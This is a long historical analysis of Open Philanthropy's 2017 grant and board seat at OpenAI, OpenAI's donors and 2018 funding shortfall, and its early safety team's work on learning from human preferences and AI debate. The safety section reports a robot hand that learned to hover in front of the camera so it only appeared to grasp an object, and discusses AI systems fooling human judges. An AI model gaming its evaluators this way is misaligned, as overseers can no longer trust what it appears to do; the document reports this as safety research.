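Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership, particularly on helping to shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making the grant so large. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organizations that only studied the risks. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it preferred building a relationship that would be useful in many situations to funding one line of research.

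The argument works only if OpenAI became important and Karnofsky could affect what it did. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, because OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI companies, but it is much harder to establish that Karnofsky could affect what the company did.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions, far more often than most outside directors visit their organizations. He expected to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done," and to press for a thorough analysis of future policy problems. He also wanted OpenAI to concentrate on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded.

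Karnofsky's role began with the research, whereas the Safety Board that Altman had suggested in 2015 would have judged finished systems. But Open Philanthropy announced no target for the number of safety researchers or their share of the budget. Only the first of Karnofsky's three aims directly concerned a technical safety team, and it depended on how much promising work he and OpenAI thought there was.

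### The smaller grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Seven months later, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. That was one-eighth of what Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI, although MIRI had worked on AI risk for well over a decade and did little else.

| | OpenAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
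| Date | March 2017 | October 2017 |
| Amount over three years | $30 million | $3.75 million |
| Average per year | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Type of grant | General support | General support |
| Main work of the recipient | Advancing AI | Reducing AI risk |
| Board seat announced with the grant | Yes | No |
| Later general support, to 2020 | None known | $2.7 million (2019) and $7.7 million (2020) |

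In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research agenda. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy later increased the amount mainly because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its advisers' opinions as a whole still left it sceptical of the quality of MIRI's research.

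Both grants were for general support, but MIRI could hardly spend its grant on anything except AI risk. MIRI expected to use most of the money for salaries. OpenAI would have had to spend 12.5% of its $30 million on safety to match MIRI's grant.

In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put Open Philanthropy's total grants for AI risk in 2017 at about $40 million. The OpenAI grant was three-quarters of that. Another $6.5 million went to technical safety research, with about $3.75 million for MIRI and about $2.75 million for groups at Berkeley and in Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. A funder that wanted as many safety researchers as possible would probably have divided the money differently, unless it thought that those groups couldn't use much more.

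Open Philanthropy aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget, but it was pleased that OpenAI had other large sources of money, because it was often reluctant to supply too much of any organization's funding. The other money made OpenAI less dependent on the grant, but it also limited the pressure Open Philanthropy could apply by threatening to stop paying.

### The price of the seat

The essayist Benjamin Ross Hoffman attacked the deal within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who had called the seat surprisingly cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something other than money, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. The grant might lead later donors who wanted to reduce AI risk to assume that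 OpenAI was a good place to give. In a companion essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he added that this would draw attention and funding away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly.

One reader who commented on Hoffman's first essay pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was pledged rather than in the bank, so $30 million might be a much larger part of the money it could actually use. The same reader suggested that the three years might be a trial, with more money to follow if the partnership went well. Another commenter thought that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky the seat for free because it valued his advice, but had attached a price so that it could more easily refuse other organizations. She also doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted.

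The reader who mentioned pledges was right, since the full $30 million would be more than a fifth of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Hoffman also wrote that if the grant was large enough to matter, it would help expand an organization he believed was increasing the danger. Open Philanthropy rejected this charge.

Hoffman's argument about endorsement was stronger than his critics allowed. Open Philanthropy had given a similar reason for keeping its 2016 grant to MIRI small, saying that a large grant might signal more approval than it intended. If it thought $500,000 would affect MIRI's reputation, it almost certainly expected $30 million to affect OpenAI's.

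However, an endorsement could also have helped OpenAI recruit safety researchers, even if the grant paid for none of them directly. Someone who cared about AI risk and was unsure about working for OpenAI might have been reassured to see a funder with the same concern on its board. Open Philanthropy hoped for something like this when it wrote about improving careers in safety research, but nobody has measured such an effect.

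In *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, a critic who disliked OpenAI recalls first hearing of the grant on 1 April 2017 and thinking it was a bad April Fools' joke. The critic soon accepted that the board seat could be worth a lot as a chance to steer the laboratory in a less destructive direction.

### Karnofsky's ties to the safety researchers

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal connections when it announced the grant. Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

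These ties could have distorted the decision to make the grant, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories were most important. It didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the discussion of OpenAI, their employer. The ties could also have made Karnofsky a less demanding overseer, since his housemates, one of them soon to be his brother-in-law, did part of the safety research he was supposed to monitor.

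In Open Philanthropy's defense, it disclosed the connections immediately, and it had consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups before deciding. Very few people in 2017 understood both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, and many of them knew each other. An adviser with no ties to any laboratory might have known too little to be useful. Karnofsky's friendships may also have helped him as a director, because safety researchers could tell him about problems an outsider would not have heard about.

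Open Philanthropy disclosed its connections to OpenAI, which let readers discount its judgement. But that judgement still wasn't independent, so its high opinion of OpenAI is weaker evidence than the same opinion from a funder without those connections.

The ties also complicate the explanation that the funder produced the safety team, because the safety researchers were already at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy. Their presence was probably one reason Open Philanthropy trusted OpenAI enough to support it. Similarly, Legg, who also worried about AI, had helped DeepMind raise money through connections that led the company to Thiel.

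### The for-profit plan of 2017

Karnofsky had been connected with OpenAI's board for about six months when the founders' talks about a for-profit company collapsed. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, whom OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes as Musk's liaison to OpenAI at the time, sent Musk a summary of what Altman had just told her. Altman had said that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces the message, which became Exhibit 159 in Musk's lawsuit.

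The message also mentions $100 million, but as a figure that Altman "threw out", not as an offer from Karnofsky. No gift of that size is known to have followed. It would have been more than three times the first grant and close to Open Philanthropy's total giving in some years.

This report is second-hand, since Zilis was passing on Altman's account of what Karnofsky thought. Altman may have had a reason to exaggerate, because Musk had just threatened to end his funding and another large donor would have strengthened Altman's position. But Altman sounds cautious in the rest of the message. He saw a definite path only to tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions. Karnofsky's irritation is also believable, since Open Philanthropy had made its grant to a nonprofit whose governance he was supposed to help oversee.

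If Altman's account is accurate, Karnofsky tried to use the prospect of more money to influence OpenAI's legal structure. Neither he nor Musk, who was withholding his gifts at the time, is known to have made funding depend on how many safety researchers OpenAI employed.

Karnofsky probably had little influence on OpenAI's decision to remain a nonprofit for the time being, because almost everyone there had heard that the for-profit plan had been dropped by the time Zilis wrote.

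The episode also suggests that Karnofsky had limited influence over governance. The published emails about who should control the new company were between Musk, his staff and the other three founders. Karnofsky may have heard about the plan separately, but he apparently took no part in the negotiations. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board as a sign of their commitment. This would have reduced the weight of Karnofsky's vote.

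The Verge reports that in January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI needed "highly credible people" on its board and called its current state "very weak". He didn't mention Karnofsky, but evidently didn't think the new director had solved the problem.

Karnofsky was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. It's unclear whether he had changed his mind, had obtained terms he could accept, or had been unable to prevent it. Even $100 million in donations would have been 1% of the $10 billion that Sutskever thought OpenAI might need for hardware.

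### The promised reviews and the end of the seat

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three-year term. Each year it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading laboratories, and how far the two organizations agreed about AI risk. To decide on a renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing that risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

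These were sensible questions, and the first was close to what an outsider would want to know, but Open Philanthropy did not promise to publish the answers. Karnofsky reported after the first year that staff had completed an internal review of the AI risk grants, covering impact and lessons learned, and might publish a summary. In his annual report, he describes "hints of impact" from the grants for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, citing examples such as a law expected to reduce Illinois's prison population. He gives no such example for OpenAI, though the grant was less than two years old and he expected most grants to take several years to show results.

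Open Philanthropy is not known to have published a review of the OpenAI grant since then, or to have renewed it. The lack of a renewal doesn't necessarily mean Open Philanthropy was disappointed. By the time the three-year grant ended in 2020, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. Another $10 million a year would have made little difference to OpenAI and bought little influence.

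Karnofsky remained on the board after the three years ended. By early 2021 the board consisted of three OpenAI executives and six directors who did not work for the company, including Karnofsky. He left that year because of a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI with her brother and others to found Anthropic, a competing laboratory. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021, but the grant doesn't seem to have given the funder a lasting right to choose a director. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic.

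Karnofsky told Patel that the grant was partly meant to let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at "a crucial early time in their development". He thought that being part of OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but he did not name any. He said he did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He also did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the matter highly debatable. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have existed in its place.

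Karnofsky had recommended the grant and held the seat, so his favorable opinion needs more specific support. People connected with the funder have given a similar account in general terms, saying that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. They have also said that the seat led to good changes they can't describe because of legal or confidentiality obligations. That may well be true, since directors usually have to keep board discussions private, but nobody outside can check it.

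Karnofsky's influence would be hard to measure even with the minutes. If he argued for more alignment research and OpenAI then hired another researcher, Amodei or Christiano might have been asking for the same thing. A director can also matter by preventing a decision, which leaves no visible result. However, Karnofsky was regularly at OpenAI and had a formal responsibility for safety, so he was better placed to help the team grow than Tallinn had been at DeepMind or Musk had chosen to be at OpenAI. No particular safety hire or project is publicly known to have resulted from his work on the board.

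The same people on the funder's side believe that OpenAI would have survived without the grant. They think that most likely either OpenAI would have run short of money and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first backers would have given more. Amodei and Christiano would then probably have continued their research at OpenAI, which would have depended on investors a little sooner.

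## OpenAI's full donor list and the shortfall of 2018

OpenAI received about $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, or 13% of the $1 billion that its backers had announced in December 2015. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave about half of the contributions. Most of the other donors never publicly explained why they gave, and the amounts many of them gave are unknown.

### Where the $1 billion came from

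Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce much more, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to an email in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He suggested a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had pledged the $1 billion himself. The launch announcement attributed the commitment to the whole group of backers without dividing it among them. Musk's email falls between the two versions, because he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not give, an amount nobody could know yet. The other donors had given around $95 million by the end of 2020, so on a literal reading Musk owed about $905 million, but he gave $38 million.

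But the email set no deadline, and the payments Musk and Altman agreed on two months after the launch totaled only $60 million over three years. The $1 billion was therefore more an ambition than a budget. The difference hardly mattered at first, because OpenAI spent only $91.5 million in its first three years.

### What arrived each year

The figures below come from OpenAI's Forms 990, as collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Net assets are what the nonprofit owned minus what it owed.

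| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $2.6m |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $7.1m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $2.2m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | $30.8m |
| Total | $130.5m | $94.8m | – |

Another $2.7 million in 2020 brings the contributions to the $133.2 million that OpenAI reported to the court.

The growth from 2017 to 2018 is partly due to timing. According to OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, a donor promised $20 million in 2017 but paid in 2018. OpenAI counted the gift in 2018 for tax purposes and in 2017 in its financial statements. If we count it in 2017, contributions fell from $53.2 million that year to $29.9 million in 2018.

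OpenAI did not name the donor in that note, but it was probably Gabe Newell of Valve, who gave $20,008,279 in 2018. Open Philanthropy still owed OpenAI $20 million at the end of 2017, but it had planned to pay that in two yearly installments.

In 2019, OpenAI moved its staff and most of its costs into its new for-profit arm. The nonprofit's accounts therefore no longer cover the whole laboratory, and its low spending that year doesn't mean that the laboratory shrank. The nonprofit also ended the year with $28.6 million more than it started with. Most of the money that donors gave in 2019 therefore did not pay for that year's research through the nonprofit's own budget.

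### The three largest known donors

Musk's $38 million was about 29% of the contributions from 2016 to 2019, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 23%, assuming it paid the whole grant on schedule.

| Donor | Amount | Share of $130.5m | Known reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $38.0m | 29% | AI risk and rivalry with Google |
| Open Philanthropy | $30.0m | 23% | AI risk |
| Gabe Newell | $20.0m | 15% | None stated |
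| All other donors | $42.5m | 33% | Mixed or unknown |

Musk's share is slightly too high because it includes rent he paid from January to September 2020. At his average of about $320,000 a month, those nine payments came to roughly $2.9 million. Without them, he gave about 27% of the 2016 to 2019 total.

OpenAI also may not have recorded all the rent as contributions. If it recorded none, Musk's remaining $25.3 million would be 19% of the total. The 2020 return suggests that OpenAI did record the rent, since the $2.7 million in contributions that year is close to the estimate for his nine rent payments. If so, by 2020 Musk was almost the only person still donating to the nonprofit, more than two years after he left its board.

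#### The first two years

Musk mattered much more while OpenAI was hiring its first safety researchers. He gave approximately $27.5 million in 2016 and 2017, against total contributions of $47 million:

27.5 ÷ 47.0 ≈ 59%

Open Philanthropy's first $10 million made up another 21%. Together, two funders who had said they were worried about AI gave about four-fifths of the money donated to OpenAI in those years, and all other donors gave about $9.5 million.

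Combining the two years accounts for money that YC.org still held at the end of 2016. However, Musk's share of the recorded contributions would be lower if YC.org spent some of his money on OpenAI's behalf. Even excluding any rent, his gifts equal more than half of the total.

In 2018 the proportions were very different. Open Philanthropy's second payment and Musk's rent came to between $13 million and $14 million, a little over a quarter of the year's contributions, while Newell gave 40%.

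### What is known about the other donors

On 20 February 2018, the day it announced Musk's departure from the board, OpenAI (2018) welcomed new donors: Newell, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Michael Seibel of Y Combinator, and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. It also said Reid Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". OpenAI said it would spend the money on staff and the computing power it needed for "consequential breakthroughs", but did not mention a safety team.

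#### Gabe Newell

Newell's gift was the second-largest on a list OpenAI gave the court of donations from people other than Musk, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. The largest was presumably Open Philanthropy's. Newell was connected to the research through Valve, which makes Dota 2, the game OpenAI was training its software to play. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that Newell was so far the only member of an informal advisory board.

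Newell's emails to Musk, as PC Gamer describes them, concern brain stimulation and a game designer's visit to SpaceX. They suggest that he was interested in new technology and friendly with OpenAI's founders. He may also have worried about AI, but without any statement saying so, he doesn't count as a safety-motivated funder.

#### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman gave through his charitable foundation, Aphorism. If the court list has one total per donor and Open Philanthropy is first on it, Hoffman gave less than Newell's $20 million.

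His reasons for donating are hard to separate. He had attended the only known meeting of Google's AI ethics board and supported OpenAI from the start, which is consistent with concern about who would control AI. He also had business interests in the field. He joined Microsoft's board in March 2017 and OpenAI's in March 2019, according to *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous summary of the court filings. Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI four months later. None of this shows that he donated for Microsoft's benefit, but it makes him a doubtful example of a safety-motivated donor.

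#### Sam Altman

Altman meets the definition of a safety-motivated funder more easily, since ten months before OpenAI's launch he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. It is unclear how much he gave. He appears to have donated some money and lent some, and the loan does not count as a contribution.

#### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn has the clearest record of concern about AI among the new donors, but he may not have given any money. Kahn also describes him as an early backer of OpenAI. Both descriptions conflict with the account that he offered to pay for safety research there but never contributed.

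OpenAI's announcement was public and made at the time, so it deserves some weight. One explanation that fits all the evidence is that Tallinn promised money, OpenAI welcomed him as a donor, and he never paid. Alternatively, he may have made a small gift that later accounts missed.

A gift Tallinn made elsewhere that winter suggests what he might have wanted. In January 2018 he gave 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, then worth about $434,000, to Faculty, a London AI company in which he had already invested. Kahn reports that the money supported a program on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable, and that Faculty's chief executive said it had helped the company hire several safety experts. Tallinn thought that methods for understanding today's systems might also reduce the danger from a system smarter than people. A gift of that size to OpenAI would have been less than 1% of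 its contributions in 2018, but it could have paid for safety research directly if he had earmarked it.

#### Alameda Research

Alameda Research was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Verge's trial update *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* names it among OpenAI's major donors but gives no amount.

Bankman-Fried later invested far more in Anthropic, a company with a stated interest in safety. Fortune (2022) reports that he led a $580 million funding round for the company. He could have been concerned about safety in 2018 too, but an investment years later is weak evidence of why his firm gave to OpenAI.

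#### Cloud companies and anonymous funds

Amazon Web Services, another major donor on The Verge's list, had a commercial reason to help because it sold computing power and OpenAI was becoming a large user of it. Its support may also have come partly as free or discounted computing rather than cash. A supplier could thus gain business from OpenAI years before OpenAI had customers of its own, but this gave the supplier no particular reason to want safety research.

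Fidelity Charitable also appears on the list, but it sponsors donor-advised funds, so the list doesn't show who recommended its gifts. Musk recommended some of them, and some of Fidelity's money in 2018 was probably rent that he paid. Adding Fidelity's gifts to Musk's may therefore count the same dollars twice.

McCaleb, Seibel and the Eatons are even harder to classify. OpenAI did not say how much any of them gave or why. Seibel worked with Altman at Y Combinator, so a personal connection may be enough to explain his gift.

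#### Influence after Musk

Musk's departure left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky as the only directors. Karnofsky, who represented Open Philanthropy, was briefly the only one who had not helped to found OpenAI. Sue Yoon, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley joined the board later in 2018, but none of the donors whom OpenAI had welcomed in February did. Newell gave twice as much that year as Open Philanthropy but received only an informal advisory role. A large donation alone evidently did not secure a board seat, and Open Philanthropy had obtained its seat by asking for one as part of the grant.

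### The share from safety-motivated funders

Safety-motivated funders gave at least about half of the money, counting only Musk and Open Philanthropy. Their $68 million is 52% of contributions from 2016 to 2019, or just under 50% without Musk's 2020 rent.

Counting every donor except Newell, whose amount is known and who gave no safety reason, gives an upper limit of 85%. The true share must be lower, because this figure includes Amazon Web Services and probably other donors who weren't thinking about AI risk. Each $10 million from such donors would lower the limit by nearly 8 percentage points.

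The lower figure depends heavily on Musk. He cited concern about AI as a reason for donating, so he meets the definition, but he also wanted a rival to Google. If that rivalry was his real motive, the figure falls by 29 percentage points to Open Philanthropy's 23%. That drop is almost as large as the 33 points that depend on all the smaller and anonymous donors.

Even the 23% is a large share for a young laboratory. At DeepMind, Tallinn supplied perhaps 2% of the money from investors, and Musk's $5 million made up less than a tenth. OpenAI depended on safety-motivated funders more than DeepMind ever did, especially before 2018.

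### Why donations fell short

OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. That total included the $20 million promised the year before, so new money in 2018 may have been as little as $30 million, although other donors could have made promises that year and paid them later.

Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts during the dispute over control, and Altman testified that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". But Musk's gifts would not have covered the shortfall. If he had paid the full $20 million for 2018 on top of the rent, and every other donor had given what they actually gave, OpenAI would have raised about $70 million.

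Musk's departure may also have discouraged other donors. Bloomberg reports that Altman told the jury some people wondered whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us or something". It is impossible to say how many gifts OpenAI lost as a result, and Altman was testifying against Musk.

Costs were the larger problem. OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $2.3 million in 2016, a fifth of its spending, to $30.6 million in 2018, almost three-fifths. ProPublica does not list computing separately, but its figures are consistent with this rise. They show that all of OpenAI's costs other than salaries and wages rose from $4.6 million to $38.4 million over the same period.

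Salaries and wages, by contrast, fell from $14.6 million to $13.2 million in 2018. OpenAI had spent nearly three times as much on pay as on cloud computing in 2016, but by 2018 it spent more than twice as much on cloud computing as on pay. The main use of general donations therefore shifted from staff to computing over those two years.

OpenAI ended 2018 with $25.9 million in total assets and owed $23.8 million. Its net assets of $2.2 million were enough for about 15 days at that year's rate of spending. It might have lasted longer, because not every debt falls due at once, but it could not plan to buy much more computing power.

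The full $100 million would only have delayed the problem. The computing bill had grown about thirteenfold in two years. At that pace it would have reached roughly $400 million in 2020, three times what OpenAI's donors gave in its first five years. Few donors could pay that much every year, and the richest of them had stopped his quarterly gifts. Safety-motivated donors could afford a laboratory made up mostly of researchers, but not one whose computing use kept growing at this rate.

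According to its court motion, OpenAI decided in 2018 to raise money from investors instead, by creating a for-profit subsidiary that could offer them a return. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, which capped investors' profits. In its 2020 tax return, OpenAI said this "capped-profit" company was meant to help "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Hoffman's foundation, one of the nonprofit's main donors, became one of the company's first investors. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was about seven and a half times the contributions the nonprofit received from 2016 to 2020.

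## OpenAI's safety team and what it cost

In July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff and a safety team of two, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a third researcher was due to start within weeks. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about $22 million that year, far more than a safety team that small could have cost.

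### Who built the team

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced its safety team when the team began. When OpenAI introduced Amodei in August 2016, it mentioned his work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, before his safety research. It gave no title for him and did not mention a safety team, although it gave Jack Clark, who arrived at about the same time, the title of Strategy and Communications Director.

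Amodei probably had a large part in creating the team. He had already published a research agenda for it, and he told Wiblin that he took little part in OpenAI's hiring "except on the safety side". The founders must at least have agreed to it. Altman had told Musk in his first proposal that safety should be a priority. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had co-written "Concrete Problems" with Amodei, Christiano and three others while Amodei was still at Google.

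OpenAI's 2016 tax return, *Form 990 (2016)* (2017), lists the safety team among the year's achievements, which makes the team sound larger than it was. At the end of 2016 it consisted of Amodei and perhaps Christiano, who was an intern before he became a full-time employee. Chris Clark signed the return on 11 December 2017, nine months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. By the time OpenAI finished the list, therefore, it had a major donor who cared about safety, and that donor had supplied one of its directors.

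OpenAI's *Team update* lists Christiano as one of seven former interns who had joined full-time, and puts the total staff at 45. TIME says he arrived in 2017, and Open Philanthropy (2017) already called him an OpenAI researcher in March, so he must have joined full-time between January and March of that year.

The third researcher may have been Geoffrey Irving. Amodei mentioned him in the July interview as a friend who used neural networks to prove theorems, and by May 2018 Irving was the first author of an OpenAI safety paper. He later managed the team. Christiano wrote in *AMA* that he took over the team when Irving left, and that he would probably have left OpenAI sooner otherwise.

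By then Amodei's job had grown to cover much more than safety. OpenAI's 2018 tax return, as ProPublica reproduces it, lists him as research director. Chris Olah, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", was on the payroll by 2019. He studied what happens inside neural networks. Amodei had told Wiblin that this was an important safety problem that the 2016 agenda left out. Christiano was still on the safety team in September 2019 (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*).

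### Before and after the 2017 grant

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant, the safety team already included Amodei and Christiano. OpenAI had earlier requested safety funding, which suggests it was planning to expand the team.

The safety team grew afterwards, but so did the rest of OpenAI. Around the start of 2017, OpenAI had two safety researchers among 45 staff, or 4.4%. In July it had three among 55, or 5.5%, counting one who was about to start, and that hire accounts for the whole difference. Contributions to OpenAI also more than doubled from 2016 to 2017, and Open Philanthropy's first $10 million must have made up more than half of the increase.

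Amodei gave Wiblin a slightly higher figure later in the conversation. When Wiblin suggested that about 5% of staff worked on safety, Amodei answered that three or four people were doing technical work on it. He was probably counting colleagues outside the team, such as Tom Brown, who had worked with him on the team's latest paper.

A lack of qualified researchers, rather than a lack of money, seems to have kept the team small. Amodei said many people were passionate about AI safety but few of them were strong enough in machine learning. OpenAI would not lower its hiring standard for people who wanted to work on safety. He hoped the team would grow "somewhat", and used the interview to invite applications. If he was right about the shortage, another $10 million would not have let him hire many more people that summer.

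### Learning a goal from people's choices

The team's first large paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", came out in June 2017. Christiano, Brown and Amodei wrote it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They wanted to train software to pursue goals that people can recognize but can't easily turn into a score. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a personal assistant that should arrange its user's appointments without telling the user's boss private information. A programmer who tried to write down every such rule would probably make a mistake, and a simple score would leave most of the rules out.

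The method has three parts, which run together:

- An agent acts in a video game or controls a simulated robot, at first randomly.
- A person watches pairs of short clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and chooses the better clip in each pair.
- A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices how much reward each moment of behavior deserves. The agent then learns to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

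The predictor learns by trying to guess the person's choices. If *A* is the total reward it predicts for the first clip and *B* the total for the second, then it estimates:

probability that the person prefers the first clip = e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*)

Suppose *A* is 2 and *B* is 1. The predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip is then about 73%. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the predictor to give higher scores to behavior like that in the second clip. To save the person's time, the researchers trained several predictors and mostly asked about pairs on which their predictions differed.

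The method needed little human help. In simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the real score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which they had no score, with around 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Results in Atari games were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting close to other cars before it could overtake them.

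An agent trained this way can also learn to appear to do a task without doing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Amodei acknowledged this kind of problem to Wiblin and called the paper "one little bit of progress" on safety.

OpenAI had no customers in 2017, though a customer could have wanted this method, since Amodei was already talking about assistants and conversation. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI might sell services to pay for more computing, Amodei replied, "I'm not sure you can sell stuff if you're nonprofit." One noncommercial reason he gave for writing the paper with DeepMind was to get the two laboratories used to working together so that they would be less likely to race each other.

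The resemblance to product research was deliberate. Amodei thought nobody could run experiments on AGI before it existed, so he looked for problems that current systems had and future ones might also have. For example, a speech recognizer trained on American accents may fail on an Indian accent, and a much more powerful system trained in a simulation may break things when it is first used in the real world. Some colleagues who read the preference paper said they now understood how people could work on safety. Others thought it was ordinary machine learning and could not see how it related to AGI.

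The paper's acknowledgements list people who read drafts and the contractors who compared the clips, but no funder. The omission is weak evidence about where the money came from, because researchers at a laboratory rarely thank their employer's donors.

### Debate between two AI systems

The robot hand fooled people in a task they could understand. An AI system would fool them even more easily in work too complicated for them to check, such as designing a computer network or a new drug. In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to deal with this problem in "AI Safety via Debate".

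Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and only the winner receives a reward. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each system has a reason to bring up whatever would hurt the other's case.

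The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A dishonest system has to defend every step of its argument, while its opponent needs to show the judge only one bad step. The paper supports this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks one system's argument can settle questions in a class called NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that experts believe is much larger. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain games. A proof would have to cover a huge number of possible replies, but in a debate the judge has to follow only one line of play.

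That result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, so it can't show that the method works with people. In the paper's main experiment, the judge was not a person but an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Two players who could both see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

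These are large improvements, but the players could not lie about a pixel. A debater using ordinary language can invent facts or appeal to the judge's prejudices, and the experiment did not test whether an honest opponent would beat such a debater.

This work would have been very hard to sell in 2018. No system then available could argue well enough for a debate to be useful, and the paper was about supervising systems that know more than their users. OpenAI was beginning to think about revenue. According to The Verge, the terms for its planned for-profit arm that Altman sent to Musk that August included a summary of how it might sell its technology. But a business looking for early products would have had little reason to start with debate. Of the three papers, this one fits concern about AI risk most clearly.

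### Human preferences and language models

In September 2019, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" applied the 2017 method to text. Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Brown, Alec Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving started with a version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced that February. A language model learns from a large collection of text to predict how a passage will continue, so it tends to imitate its sources whether or not people like the result.

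Hired workers read four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the researchers then trained the language model to produce text that the predictor scored highly. They also had to keep the model from finding strange text that happened to get a high score, so they subtracted a penalty:

reward = predicted score − β × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

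Here *p* is the probability the new model gives a piece of text, *q* is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a certain sentence, it loses about 2.3β points for writing it. The model can therefore change its style, but it loses points if it moves far from normal English.

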